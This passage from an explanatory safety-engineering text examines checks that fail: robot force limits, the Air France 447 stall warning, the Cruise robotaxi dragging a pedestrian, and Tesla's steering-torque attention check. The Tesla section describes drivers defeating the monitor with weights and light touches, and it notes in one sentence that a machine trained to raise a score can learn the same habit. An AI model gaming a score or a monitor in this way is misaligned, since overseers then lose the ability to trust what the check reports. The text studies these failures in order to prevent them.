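The new edition did restrict the word "collaborative" to applications, meaning the robot together with its tool, workpiece, surroundings and task. The American version replaces "collaborative robot" with "collaborative application" throughout, according to Wiley Industry News' *ANSI and A3 publish revised R15.06 industrial robot safety standard* (2025). This addresses the knife example, since an arm that is acceptable with a foam gripper can be unacceptable with a blade.

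According to *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments*, the final draft of the new edition also contained a simpler rule, which treated any contact below 0.25 m/s in a reduced-speed mode as safe. By the speed formula, an arm with 100 kg of moving parts would hit a trapped hand with about 480 N at that speed. The limits allow only 280 N, even for a brief peak, so a robot could obey the speed rule and still break the force limit that the rule is meant to stand for.

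For hazards that the limits don't cover, the standard relies on a risk assessment of each application. The engineer has to ask who will be nearby, what they will reach for and what could trap them, and then choose protective measures. The engineer can identify hazards such as the screwdriver or the platform edge at this stage, but safety depends on the engineer thinking of them.

Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) reviewed the force limits in *Collision and injury criteria when working with collaborative robots*, while ISO/TS 15066 was still a draft. HSE examined the evidence for the limits and the methods for testing them, and considered whether the overall approach was likely to protect people. The review also covered human error, equipment failure rates and protective clothing, which a table of forces does not include. In June 2026, HSE announced in *Britain’s health and safety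 regulator to create its first ever joint industry* that it would write practical guidance on collaborative robots with two industry bodies.

### Humanoid robots

ISO/TS 15066 covers only industrial robots, so it does not apply to a humanoid in a home, although ISO suggests that its principles may be useful elsewhere. Its limits are hard to apply even to a humanoid in a factory, because the method depends on the robot being safe once it stops. An arm bolted to a bench can lock its brakes, but a robot on two legs has to keep moving to stay upright and may fall if it loses power. A 60 kg humanoid lying on someone's chest presses down with up to 590 N, four times the clamping limit, even with every motor switched off. In 2025 an ISO group was drafting a separate standard, ISO 25785-1, for robots that depend on active balance.

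In November 2025, Robert Gruendel sued the American robotics company Figure AI, where he had been head of product safety. He alleged that Figure's humanoid robots were powerful enough to fracture a human skull and that the company had dismissed him for raising safety concerns. Figure denied the allegations and said it had dismissed him for poor performance.

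## A stall warning that stopped as the stall deepened: Air France 447

An aircraft in flight can't stop when a sensor fails, as a robot arm bolted to a bench usually can, so its designers have to decide how each system should behave while a reading is missing. The Airbus A330's designers kept the stall warning silent whenever the measured speed was too low for them to trust the warning's sensors. On 1 June 2009, an A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris as Air France 447 stalled at about 38,000 feet and fell into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. The warning sounded for 54 seconds and then stopped while the aircraft was still stalled.

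### How the A330 detects a stall

An aircraft's angle of attack is the angle at which it meets the oncoming air. A larger angle gives more lift until the air stops following the upper surface of the wing. Lift then drops and drag rises sharply. This is a stall, and pilots recover from it by lowering the nose. The angle of attack differs from the angle of the nose above the horizon. Flight 447 fell with its nose about 15° up, but it was dropping so steeply that it met the air at about 40°.

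The A330 measures the angle of attack with small vanes that line up with the airflow. It measures speed with three Pitot probes, forward-facing tubes that register the pressure of the air entering them. Normally the flight computers keep the angle too low for a stall, whatever the pilot does. If the computers reject the speed readings, the aircraft loses this protection and can only warn the pilot, with a synthetic voice repeating "stall", a cricket sound and a light. According to the *Final Report* (2012) by the BEA, the French air-accident investigators, the warning sounds when the highest valid angle of attack exceeds a threshold.

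The stall warning's angle-of-attack threshold gets lower as the aircraft approaches the speed of sound. The computer sets it from the highest valid speed, so one working speed probe is enough to keep it low. One vane that reads high is enough to set off the alarm. Both design choices err towards warning too often. In cruise, the normal angle of attack is only about 1.5° below the threshold.

The weak point was the definition of "valid". If all three measured speeds are below 60 knots, the system marks all three angles as invalid. The warning then cannot sound, because the rule has no angle to compare with the threshold. Similarly, the household robot complied with its rule about people's temperatures while facing a wall, because it had no person's temperature to check.

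### From blocked probes to silence

The captain was resting and two co-pilots were in the cockpit when ice crystals blocked the Pitot probes. The speed on the left-hand display fell from about 275 knots to 60. As intended, the computers detected the disagreement between the probes, disconnected the autopilot and switched to the mode without stall protection. But they could not find the correct speed by comparing the probes while all three were blocked. The pilot flying pulled the nose up, and the aircraft climbed at up to 7,000 feet per minute, losing speed.

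| Seconds after the autopilot disconnected | Event | Stall warning |
|---|---|---|
| 5 to 8 | Pilot raises the nose | Sounds twice, for less than a second each time |
| 46 | Angle of attack reaches about 6° | Starts to sound continuously |
| 100 | Angle of attack above 40°, descent at about 10,000 feet per minute | Stops |
| About 130 | Pilot lowers the nose and the angle of attack decreases | Sounds again |
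| 263 | Aircraft hits the sea | |

The stall warning stopped at 100 seconds because the stall itself had made the airspeed readings fall again. A forward-facing tube registers too little pressure when air meets it steeply from below. Ice was not the cause, because the probes had cleared by then, and about half a minute earlier the three displayed speeds had agreed at about 185 knots.

The aircraft was moving faster than that. The last recorded values were a ground speed of 107 knots and a descent rate of 10,912 feet per minute, or 108 knots. Ignoring wind, these combine to about 150 knots. The day after BEA published its first account of the flight recorder data, CONF iture (2011), a member of the pilots' forum PPRuNe, objected that an aircraft falling at 100 knots had plenty of airflow to align the vanes.

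The BEA counted ten times that the stall warning came back after it first stopped. A clear nose-down input could bring it back by reducing the angle of attack and raising the measured speed above 60 knots, which made the angle readings valid again. The warning then sounded because every valid reading was at least 35°, high enough to trigger it. At least twice, the pilot flying responded by raising the nose, and the warning stopped.

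Not every return followed this pattern. An Airbus source quoted by the aviation news site FlightGlobal counted eight warnings in the 75 seconds after the first silence. Four occurred while the pilot was holding the stick fully back, and two during movements that seemed unrelated to the alarm. The source accepted that the other two were "possibly consistent" with a reaction to it. The measured speed was fluctuating around the cut-off as the aircraft pitched and rolled, so the alarm could start without any corrective action. (The figure of more than 70 soundings in AINonline's *Air France 447 Probe Raises Questions about Stall Warning Ergonomics* (2012) presumably counts each repetition of the voice.)

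### How the wrong action could silence the alarm

The warning was silent in normal flight, sounded as the stall began and fell silent again when the stall was deepest, so silence could mean either normal flight or a deep stall. In the second case it was a false acceptance, because a check meant to keep bad data out of the alarm had silenced it in the most dangerous part of its range.

The warning could mislead a pilot about which way to move the stick, which was worse than losing the alarm altogether. Pulling back deepened the stall but could stop the noise, while pushing forward, the correct response, could start it. At low speeds the threshold is an angle of attack of about 10°, so a pilot recovering correctly from 40° would have had to keep pushing through some 30° of continuous warning before the angle was low enough to stop it. A pilot judging by the alarm alone would have learned to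 pull back, much as the simulated vehicle learned to stay on the hot disc, where its camera showed nothing wrong.

Bad speed readings had already interfered with the alarm once, in a different way. BEA calculated that the first brief warnings should have lasted several seconds. They probably stopped early because all three probes were reading low, which suddenly raised the warning threshold to about 10°. The crew heard two fragments of a warning, and one co-pilot asked what it was.

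### What the crew may have believed

The French pilots' union SNPL argued that the pilots were following the alarm, though none of the evidence above shows that they were. The union told FlightGlobal that "each time they reacted appropriately the alarm triggered inside the cockpit". Air France also blamed the "misleading stopping and starting" of the warning, in a statement reproduced in Occupational Health & Safety's *AF447 Report Triggers Alarm Bells* (2011). The Airbus source replied that the stall was obvious and pointed to the 54 seconds of continuous warning.

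The timing supports Airbus's position on how the stall began. The alarm worked correctly throughout those 54 seconds, and neither co-pilot mentioned it or lowered the nose enough. When the alarm stopped, the angle of attack was already above 40°. The cut-out therefore cannot have caused the stall, though it may have made a late recovery less likely.

BEA gives only possible reasons why the crew did not respond to the stall warning. They may not have registered the sound, since an alert about the aircraft's altitude had sounded for 34 of the 46 seconds before the continuous warning began. They may have dismissed it after the two earlier fragments. The pilot flying may have mistaken the shaking of a stall for a sign of excessive speed. The flight director, a pair of bars on the display that show the pilot where to steer, had also reappeared and was indicating a climb.

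The captain came back into the cockpit seconds before the stall warning first stopped. The investigators concluded that its stops and starts certainly made the situation harder for him to analyse, though they thought it was doubtless too late by then to regain control.

The cut-out does not appear in BEA's list of causes, which includes the iced probes, the pilot's abrupt inputs, and the crew's failure to apply the procedure for unreliable speed or recognise the stall. A lack of training in flying manually at high altitude and a cockpit display that never clearly showed that the speeds disagreed contributed to the crew's errors. Like this crew, many crews in the 17 similar incidents BEA compared doubted the stall warning, considering it inconsistent with their situation.

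A stall warning could still be effective when it operated normally. In 2003, the crew of a TAM A330 with iced probes also pulled up sharply and set off the stall warning several times. They responded by pushing the nose down hard, and the plane's altitude varied by less than 600 feet.

### Why the check existed, and what could replace it

A vane needs moving air to align it. On a parked or slowly taxiing aircraft, it can rest at almost any angle, so an alarm without a validity check might sound at the gate. BEA says the cut-out is meant to prevent spurious warnings. Pilots trust an alarm less if it often sounds for no reason, so the designers were solving a real problem.

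Their solution relied on the domain assumption that an aircraft with a measured speed below 60 knots is not flying. This is true in ordinary service, because an A330 cannot stay up at speeds that low. According to FlightGlobal, BEA described the extreme angles reached by flight 447 as "never encountered in flight tests, or even considered".

After the accident, pilots proposed other conditions for disabling the warning. Another PPRuNe member, rudderrudderrat (2011), wanted disabling to depend only on whether the wheels were carrying weight. Another possibility raised in the same discussion was to require both weight on the wheels and a low speed. A third approach is to let the warning stop only when a valid reading shows that the angle of attack has decreased.

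| Warning disabled when | Effect on flight 447 | Main objection |
|---|---|---|
| Measured speed is below 60 knots (the actual rule) | Stops during the stall | A deep stall lowers the measured speed |
| The wheels carry weight | Keeps sounding | A switch stuck on "ground" silences it at every speed |
| Both | Keeps sounding | A switch stuck on "air" causes false alarms while taxiing |
| Measured speed is below 60 knots, unless the warning has already started | Keeps sounding | One false reading can start an alarm that does not stop |

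The Warsaw accident had shown that landing-gear switches can register "air" on the runway. That error would do little harm here, because the vanes work well at landing speed. A switch stuck on "ground" is more serious, since it could silence the alarm just after take-off, when the aircraft has the least height in which to recover. Requiring both conditions to silence the alarm limits that fault to speeds at which an airliner should not be flying. This option seems the best of the four, because its typical failure is a nuisance on the ground.

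Changing the alarm's logic might not be enough. As HazelNuts39 and RetiredF4 (2013) discussed on the forum, the unit that processes the vane signals sends the code "No Computed Data" instead of an angle when the speed is below 60 knots. The warning computer then has no angle to use, regardless of whether the wheel sensors indicate that the aircraft is in the air. Engineers would also have to change the unit that discards the angle and check every other system that receives the angle from it.

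Airbus already offered another option, the Back-Up Speed Scale, which replaces the speed display with coloured bands based on the angle of attack. In *AF 447 Thread No. 12* (2014), PPRuNe members A33Zab and Turbine D debated whether it would have helped. It keeps the stall warning available at all speeds, but the crew must first switch off all three air data units, so they must already have recognised that the speeds are wrong. Airbus also advised against using it above 25,000 feet, where its bands do not account for the lower stall angle at high speed. Flight 447 was well above that height when the trouble began.

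### The recommendation on stall-warning logic

BEA drafted a recommendation on the stall warning in 2011 but withdrew it as "premature" before publishing its interim report. FlightGlobal reported that SNPL suspected the investigators of protecting the manufacturer at the pilots' expense and threatened to stop cooperating. In its final report a year later, BEA asked the European regulator, EASA, to require a review of how the warning works in flight when measured speeds are very low. It also recommended studying an angle-of-attack display for pilots, and a visual stall warning to accompany the sound.

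The changes that BEA listed as already under way concerned the probes, procedures and pilot training, and none altered the alarm's logic. A European certification rule, discussed in a forum exchange between Owain Glyndwr and DozyWannabe (2012) days after the final report, does address the problem. It requires a stall warning to continue until the angle of attack has fallen to roughly where the warning began. According to the exchange, the rule came in after the accident and effectively prohibits a cut-off based on speed. The rule was not a response to the recommendation, which came later, and certification rules generally apply to new designs rather than to aircraft already in service.

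### Treating a missing reading as a separate state

An angle-of-attack reading could be missing because the aircraft is parked or because it is in a deep stall, so a rule that errs on the side of safety cannot treat a missing reading as safe. But sounding the alarm whenever the reading is missing would set it off in aircraft parked at the gate. The system needs a third state, "unknown", with its own response, which other readings can help to choose. Flight 447's altimeter, for example, showed that the aircraft was miles above the sea and therefore not parked.

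The alarm could also use the last valid reading. If the angle of attack cannot fall by more than 5° per second, then after a valid reading of 40° it must stay above a 10° threshold for at least six seconds, so the alarm should continue for that long even with no new data. After that, the cockpit could show that the stall warning is unavailable, which pilots cannot infer from silence. The message would need its own prominent place, because the A330's failure display has seven lines, and on flight 447 the message would have had to share them with a stream of others.

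Statisticians say that data are "missing not at random" when the chance of losing a value depends on the value itself. This happened on flight 447, where a high angle of attack lowered the measured speed, which in turn caused the angle-of-attack reading to be rejected as invalid. A fire alarm that discarded temperatures above 150 °C as sensor faults would have the same defect. Engineers need to ask of every validity check whether the harm could cause it to reject the reading and, if so, treat a missing reading as a possible sign of the harm.

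They can also test how an alarm responds to the actions people might take, by simulating the hazard and confirming that the right action never starts the alarm and the wrong one never stops it. For the A330, a full simulation would have been difficult. BEA could reproduce flight 447's motion only until three seconds after the continuous warning began, because the model was valid only within the range covered by flight tests. But finding the cut-out required only asking what the alarm would do if the measured speed fell below 60 knots in flight.

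## A robotaxi that dragged a pedestrian to reach a safe stop: Cruise, 2023

On 2 October 2023, the software driving a Cruise robotaxi in San Francisco lost track of a pedestrian about two seconds before the car hit her. It then wrongly located her beside the car. The car ran over her, stopped, and then pulled forward about 20 feet with her underneath, because it was programmed to get out of traffic after a side collision. She survived with severe injuries.

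The car belonged to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel and the engineering consultancy Exponent to investigate, and published their reports with many technical passages blacked out (Cruise, 2024). Philip Koopman, a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, combined the two reports into a single timeline in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024).

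### What "minimal risk condition" means

A driverless car that can't finish a trip needs a state to end in. The industry calls this state the minimal risk condition, a term from J3016, a set of definitions by the engineering body SAE International. The 2021 edition defines it as a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash when a trip cannot or should not continue. The definition doesn't require anyone to measure the risk or show that it is the lowest available, and Koopman notes that SAE excludes safety from J3016's scope.

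BSI, the British standards body, uses slightly wider wording. In its *Minimal risk condition* (2023), the purpose is to reduce the risk of "a collision or other loss". The phrase "or other loss" matters here because dragging someone the car has already hit is arguably a loss without a new collision.

Newer rules keep the idea of a stable stop. California DMV's 2026 rules, *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, incorporate the 2021 edition of J3016. UN Regulation No. 185, which GlobalAutoRegs (2026) lists as adopted in June 2026, covers the approval of automated driving systems. Its drafters preferred the more modest term "mitigated risk condition" for such a stop. Under draft guidance in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, the car should end up fully stopped with the parking brake on, perhaps in its lane, on the shoulder or in the nearest parking spot. The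 regulation's performance requirements don't specify the end state or how to reach it.

SAE pointed out in an April 2026 proposal, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), that manufacturers have to report a car's failure to reach a minimal risk condition when it needs to. They don't have to report under that heading if the car reaches the condition in an unsafe place, or if conflicts occur on the way. Cruise's car did reach a stable stop, so Cruise would not have had to report the incident under this heading, although it would presumably have had to report the injury.

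The term also has two meanings that people tend to confuse, which Stanford Center for Internet and Society (2022) calls the attainable and the expected condition. The attainable condition is what the car can achieve given the limits of the vehicle, the surroundings and its driving software. The expected condition is what it should achieve given the vehicle and the surroundings, with no allowance for weak software. J3016 defines the attainable condition. Under that definition, a car with worse software has an easier target, and a car that can't detect a person underneath it can meet that target while the person is still there.

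### From the first impact to the final stop

The pedestrian stepped into a crosswalk against the signal, crossed the Cruise car's lane and paused in the next one, where oncoming traffic blocked her way. A human-driven Nissan hit her there and threw her into the path of the Cruise car. The Nissan's driver fled. Times in the table count from when the Cruise car hit her.

| Seconds | Event | Speed of the Cruise car (mph) |
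|---|---|---|
| −2.9 | Nissan hits the pedestrian at 21.7 mph | 17.6 |
| −2.0 | Cruise's software loses her track, then regains it only intermittently | 17.6 |
| −0.78 | She lands in the Cruise car's lane, 21.5 feet ahead | 18.4 |
| −0.25 | Software commands braking and a swerve to the right | 19.1 |
| 0 | Front bumper hits her; software registers a side impact | 18.6 |
| 0.23 | Left front wheel runs over her | Braking |
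| 1.78 | Car stops | 0 |
| 1.83 | Car starts to pull over, dragging her | Up to 7.7 |
| 3.8 | Traction control reacts to a slipping wheel | Moving |
| 5.8 | Mismatch between wheel speeds triggers a stop | Slowing |
| 8.8 | Car comes to rest | 0 |

It is disputed whether the car should have avoided hitting her at all. Exponent, in its report for Cruise, calculates that braking at −0.78 seconds would have prevented contact, but adds that a human driver could hardly have reacted in time. Koopman objects that Exponent compares the car with a human at some points and with a fast, confident machine at others. He also points out that the car more than doubled its speed while she was crossing its lane, because the software predicted that she would be gone by the time it arrived.

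The dragging is much less open to dispute. Exponent itself says an alert human driver would have noticed an impact and not have driven on without investigating.

Cruise told reporters that the car "came to a complete stop immediately after impacting the struck pedestrian". The car did stop, but only for about a twentieth of a second before it moved again, dragging the pedestrian. According to the Quinn Emanuel report, Cruise's communications team kept giving out the statement after senior members of the team knew the car had moved again. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, accusing the company of not disclosing the dragging.

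### What the sensors picked up

The car had plenty of evidence that something was wrong:

| Evidence | What the software did with it |
|---|---|
| A pedestrian tracked for 36 seconds, then lost beside the car | Used the unreliable remains of the track to locate the impact |
| Something occupying the road just ahead | Braked and steered right |
| A raised leg, visible to the lidar | Placed the collision at the side |
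| Feet and lower legs, visible to the left side camera from the impact to the final stop | Detected the legs briefly, but never classified or tracked them |
| A wheel running over her, which set off the anti-lock brakes | Went on to pull over |
| A wheel slipping because her body resisted the car's motion | Kept pulling over |
| One rear wheel turning out of step with the others | Treated it as a fault in the car and stopped |

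According to Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-086* (2023), filed with the federal road-safety regulator, the choice to pull over depended on factors including who was involved in the collision, where the impact occurred and how severe it seemed. The location mattered because a frontal collision would have led to an emergency stop, whereas a side collision led to a pullover. Recognising the pedestrian as a person would have made no difference, because the software already treated anything it hit as a possible person unless the object was a vehicle or similarly large.

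To work out the location, the software checked where its tracking had placed the object just before impact. This tracking relied on lidar, which measures distance with laser light and had a blind area close to the car. The pedestrian lay low in front of the bumper, where the car's body hid most of her. The lidar could detect only one leg, bent up and out towards the next lane. The software used that partial view and an interrupted track to place her at the side of the car.

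The car never revised that decision. The side camera had her legs in view, but the software never identified them as part of the person the car had just hit. The software used the wheel data to check for malfunctions, which Cruise's cars ranked in five "degraded states", from a minor fault that could wait until the end of the shift to a total loss of the main driving system. Each state described how well the car could still drive.

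When a wheel spun against the woman's leg, the car's systems flagged a failed wheel-speed sensor, according to Luu, a programmer who published detailed notes on the investigation. The sensor was working and its reading was correct, but the false diagnosis stopped the car, which could otherwise have continued for up to 100 feet. Exponent calls the stop "immediate", but Koopman reads Cruise's own scale as prescribing a gradual stop, which fits the three seconds the car took.

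### A goal with no term for the person underneath

Much of the report's detail on planning is blacked out, but the goal of the pullover can be written roughly as:

goal reached = (speed is zero) and (car is in the outermost lane)

Both terms in the goal described the car. Moving the car could injure anyone underneath or caught against it, but the goal had no term for whether anyone was there. A car that dragged a person to the kerb would satisfy the goal as well as one that pulled over on an empty street.

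The side camera recorded her legs throughout, but the software lost that information in processing, as the world model's encoder did when it discarded a block that was plainly in the picture. In the hot-disc simulation, by contrast, the colour camera could not detect heat at all. Once Cruise's software had reduced the collision to "side impact", it responded the same way whether a person had been knocked clear of the car or trapped under it.

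When the car first stopped, it was already where it was meant to stop, in the outermost lane. But its software's map mislabelled the edge of that lane, so the car drove on to find a better spot. With a correct map, it would probably have stayed there, but only by luck, since the same rule would still have moved it if it had hit her one lane further in.

The rule depended on the domain assumption that getting out of traffic after a side collision reduces the danger. This is usually true, because other vehicles may run into a stationary car, but it is false when the person who was hit is still in contact with the car.

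A safe-side rule would allow the car to move after hitting a possible person only if everything the sensors had recorded ruled out someone being underneath. If the car lost track of a pedestrian next to its bumper, it would have to stay where it was. Koopman proposes nearly the same rule, that the car should not move at all until the position of every vulnerable road user is unambiguous. The map error would then not matter, because the car would not be allowed to look for another place to stop.

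### What STPA would have asked

Safety engineers have two established methods for finding this kind of gap before an accident. One is STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis), which comes from Nancy Leveson at MIT and treats safety as a control problem. Its users first list the losses they want to prevent, then diagram who or what gives each command and what feedback comes back. They then ask how each command could cause harm even if every component works.

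STPA gives four ways in which a command can be unsafe. Applied to "pull over after a collision", they produce this:

| How a command can be unsafe | Example for the pullover |
|---|---|
| It is missing when needed | The car stays in a fast lane and a lorry hits it |
| It comes when it should not | The car moves with a person underneath |
| It comes too early, too late or in the wrong order | The car moves before anyone has checked where the person is |
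| It ends too soon or lasts too long | The car stops across a cycle lane, or keeps pulling while a wheel slips |

Filling in this table doesn't require imagining the Nissan, which is an advantage because Cruise's staff found the actual sequence hard to take seriously. Koopman reports that they called tracking a pedestrian through such an impact "unrealistic" and an "insane hypothetical". The sequence involving the Nissan was very rare, but a person ending up under a car is less so, because it can happen in many ways, such as falling off a scooter or slipping at the kerb.

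The analyst would next ask why the controller might give the unsafe command. In STPA, a controller acts on a process model, its internal representation of what it controls, which may be wrong or incomplete. The model in Cruise's software included the location of the impact. The analyst would ask whether it could also represent a person under the car, and which feedback could supply that information. The lidar couldn't reliably supply it this close to the car, but the side camera, the wheels or a human watching the video might have.

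This leads to a requirement that engineers can test. After hitting what may be a person, the car must stay still until the software or a human has established where that person is. Using the method doesn't guarantee that a company will accept the requirement, because a team that considers the hazard absurd can still delete its row from the completed table.

### Harm without a broken part: ISO 21448

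Exponent found no hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed to the accident. Koopman takes this as a reason to look for what ISO 21448, a 2022 road vehicle standard, calls functional insufficiencies.

The standard covers the "safety of the intended functionality", which concerns harm from a system that does what its designers built it to do. (A companion standard, ISO 26262, covers malfunctioning electronics.) An insufficiency can be in the specification, when it leaves out something that matters, or in performance, when the system's abilities fall short. A triggering condition is a situation in which either kind of insufficiency leads to dangerous behaviour.

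The Cruise accident had both problems. The specification allowed a pullover without a check for anyone under the car, and the lidar and tracking performed poorly close to the bumper. The recall report describes the triggering condition in almost the same terms as the standard, as a collision with a pedestrian low on the ground in the car's path.

An engineer following ISO 21448 would have asked where each sensor has blind spots, which decisions rely on that sensor in those areas, and what happens if a person is there. An inexpensive test is to lay a dummy in front of the bumper in various poses, including one with a leg in the air, and check where the software locates the impact.

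The standard also sorts scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether they are known. Its users try to make the known hazards acceptably safe and to find the unknown ones. Ordinary driving is a slow way to find them. The 2023 collision was the first involving a Cruise car to injure a pedestrian in more than five million miles. Five million miles without a pedestrian injury would have shown, with 95% confidence, only that the injury rate was below about one in 1.7 million miles. They would have shown almost nothing about how the car behaves after such a collision, because none had occurred.

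Cruise's chief executive, Kyle Vogt, called the accident an "edge case" the next day, and he and the chief operating officer decided against grounding the fleet. ISO 21448 lets engineers weigh how rare a scenario is, so rarity can be a legitimate argument. It is a weak one when the harm is severe and the car could prevent it by staying still for a few seconds.

California now requires an applicant's safety case, its structured argument that its cars are safe, to cover the "safety of the intended function" as well as malfunctions. According to the legal blog Inside Global Tech, the system must also not pose an unreasonable risk of "exacerbating injury". That phrase describes the dragging better than "crash" does, though the rules don't define "unreasonable risk".

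### The recall, and when staying put is dangerous

In November 2023, Cruise recalled the software in all 950 of its driverless systems. Cruise reported that with the update, the car "would have remained stationary" on 2 October. The published description of the remedy mentions a change to the collision-detection software but doesn't specify whether the new version can detect a person under the car or is just less likely to move after a collision.

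Staying put can also be the wrong choice. A car that stops on a motorway or a level crossing may be hit, and an electric car whose battery catches fire is a danger to anyone trapped beneath it. Before the accident, San Francisco officials had repeatedly complained that stranded Cruise cars obstructed traffic and emergency crews. Koopman suspects that this pressure encouraged a design that moved so quickly. Companies still face such pressure, because the California DMV requires those applying to deploy fully driverless cars to list every vehicle immobilisation from the previous 12 months.

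A car should usually stay where it is, even if it is resting on someone. When the Cruise car finally stopped, a tyre was on at least one of the woman's legs. Firefighters asked Cruise's remote staff to keep the car in place, then freed her with heavy rescue tools. No one could have ruled out that driving off her would make her injuries worse.

Often a robotaxi only needs to wait until a human has looked at the scene. Koopman (2024), in *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap*, argues that waiting for remote confirmation would have avoided the dragging entirely. Cruise's operators in Arizona had a video and audio link within five seconds of the impact, while the car was still moving, and one later recalled that "you could see and hear the bumps". If the car had stayed at its first stop, it would have waited little more than three seconds for them to connect.

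A remote check can also fail. The link may drop, and Cruise first classified this accident as a minor collision, based on information from the remote centre. Koopman would also have kept a safety driver in the car, who could have intervened immediately, although keeping safety drivers attentive is itself a problem.

A car that stays still also does nothing to get help for the person under it. Koopman found no indication that Cruise or its contractors called the emergency services. A bystander called them about two minutes after the impact.

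## Steering-wheel torque as a measure of a driver's attention

Unlike the Cruise robotaxi, most cars that can steer themselves still depend on the person in the driver's seat. In SAE Level 2, or partial automation, the car steers and controls its speed. The safety requirement is that the driver pays attention to the road and can take over when the system makes a mistake. No sensor measures attention, so Tesla's early Autopilot used a proxy, the small turning force (torque) that a hand applies to the steering wheel.

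The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US accident investigator, examined four Tesla crashes that happened between 2016 and 2019 with Autopilot on. Three of the Tesla drivers died.

### How Autopilot used the reading

Autopilot combines a cruise control that follows the car in front with Autosteer, which keeps the car in its lane. If the car detected no torque on the steering wheel for a set time, it displayed a message asking the driver to hold the wheel. Two chimes followed, and if the car still detected no torque, it slowed to a stop with its hazard lights flashing. Any detectable torque cancelled the warnings and restarted the timer. According to the NTSB's *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* (2017), the first message came after one to five minutes at speeds above 45 mph. At lower speeds it came only on some curves.

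In signal temporal logic, a three-minute version of this sensor rule is:

G F[0,180] (torque ≥ threshold)

The rule requires some detectable torque on the steering wheel at least once every 180 seconds. A driver who touches the wheel for one second every three minutes satisfies the rule with hands off the wheel more than 99% of the time.

The domain assumption is that someone who applies force to the wheel is watching the road. In an ordinary car this is nearly always true, because a driver has to see the road to know which way to turn. Autosteer removes that connection, since the car steers and a slight force on the wheel is enough to satisfy the torque check whether or not the driver has looked up.

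A torque check can falsely reject attentive drivers. A driver can watch the road closely with both hands in their lap, and Tesla told investigators that a light touch on the wheel sometimes fails to register. The check can also pass a driver who is reading a phone, because the weight of a resting hand is usually enough to register. That driver can produce the same readings as one who rests a hand on the wheel while watching the road, so torque fails the indistinguishability test.

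### Hands detected in four crashes

| Crash | Time on Autopilot | Hands detected | Warnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Williston, Florida, May 2016 | 37 min | 25 s | 7 messages, 6 of them followed by a chime |
| Culver City, California, January 2018 | 29 min 4 s | 78 s | 4 messages and 1 chime in the last 13 min 48 s |
| Mountain View, California, March 2018 | Over 21 min | About 66% of the time | 2 messages and 1 chime, none in the last 15 min |
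| Delray Beach, Florida, March 2019 | Final 9.9 s | Not in the last 7.7 s | None |

At Williston, a lorry turned across the road and the Tesla went under its trailer at 74 mph. The NTSB concluded that either driver had time to prevent the crash. The car had issued seven messages and detected torque seven times, which suggests that the driver touched the wheel when told to and then let go. The touches lasted less than four seconds on average.

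The Culver City driver ran into a parked fire engine at 31 mph and was not injured. He was having coffee and a bagel, and said he had kept a hand on the wheel with that hand resting on his knee. NTSB's *Rear-End Collision Between a Car Operating with Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (2019) also reports that a witness thought he was looking down at a phone or similar device. The car detected no torque in the last 3 minutes 41 seconds before the crash. It gave no warning because, at low speed, warnings began only after ten minutes without torque.

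The Mountain View crash is the strongest evidence against the measure, because the driver's hands were on the wheel for much of the trip. NTSB's *Collision Between a Sport Utility Vehicle Operating With Partial Driving Automation* (2020) found that the car had detected torque for about two thirds of the time on Autopilot and for 57% of the final minute. A game was open on the driver's phone at the time, and the phone's data use was consistent with someone playing it. Autopilot steered into the paved wedge between the motorway and an exit, and the car hit the end of a concrete barrier at 71 mph without the driver braking or steering. On two earlier commutes, Autopilot had steered left in what appeared to be the same place, and he had corrected it within two seconds.

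At Delray Beach, another lorry crossed the road. The driver had switched Autosteer on 9.9 seconds before the impact, and NTSB's *Collision Between Car Operating with Partial Driving Automation and Truck-Tractor Semitrailer* (2020) found no torque on the steering wheel in the last 7.7 seconds. At 69 mph, the car travelled about 240 metres in that time. IMPO's *NTSB Blames Drivers, Tesla, Lax Regulations in Florida Crash* reports Tesla's statement that eight seconds was too short to trigger a warning, so the driver was still complying with the sensor rule when he died.

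After Williston, the NTSB called torque a "poor surrogate" for engagement because driving is a visual task. It asked six carmakers to develop a better way to measure engagement, and by February 2020 Tesla was the only one that had not formally replied. These crashes also had causes other than inattention. Both lorry drivers in Florida failed to give way, and the Mountain View driver would probably have survived if California had repaired a crushed safety cushion in front of the barrier.

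The delay before a warning was a separate weakness. In most crashes, a driver has less than three seconds to react, according to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). By 2020 Tesla had shortened the delay at 90 mph to 10 seconds, during which a car travels a quarter of a mile. Faster prompts seem to help. In a NHTSA study cited by NTSB, drivers were more attentive when prompted after two seconds of disengagement than after seven.

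### Satisfying the sensor on purpose

Unlike the shock absorbers at Warsaw, a driver who wants to look at a phone has a reason to satisfy the sensor, because the warnings are annoying and ignoring them eventually stops the car. The driver also learns how to satisfy it from the car's messages. The message on the Mountain View car was "Apply light force to steering wheel", which is an instruction to produce the reading and doesn't mention looking at the road.

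Drivers could restart the clock by touching the wheel or by using other controls, including the turn signal, the cruise-control lever and any button or scroll wheel on the steering wheel, according to NTSB. Some owners hung weights on the wheel. In 2018, NHTSA ordered the maker of one such weight, the Autopilot Buddy, to stop selling it. In 2021, engineers at the magazine Consumer Reports showed that a Tesla would drive around a test track with a weighted chain on the wheel and nobody in the driver's seat.

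Once drivers learn this, the reading becomes less informative even though the sensor works as before. Suppose that half of drivers are attentive at any moment, and that during each check 90% of the attentive ones touch the wheel, compared with 20% of the others. A touch then raises the probability that the driver is attentive from 50% to 82%. If the inattentive drivers learn to touch the wheel just as often, a touch leaves the probability at 50%. (A machine trained to raise a score can learn the same kind of habit without any wish to deceive.)

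Penalties do not necessarily keep drivers attentive. After the Williston crash, Tesla made Autosteer unavailable for up to an hour once a driver had received three alerts. This discourages drivers from ignoring alerts, but a driver who nudges the wheel in time can still read while the car steers.

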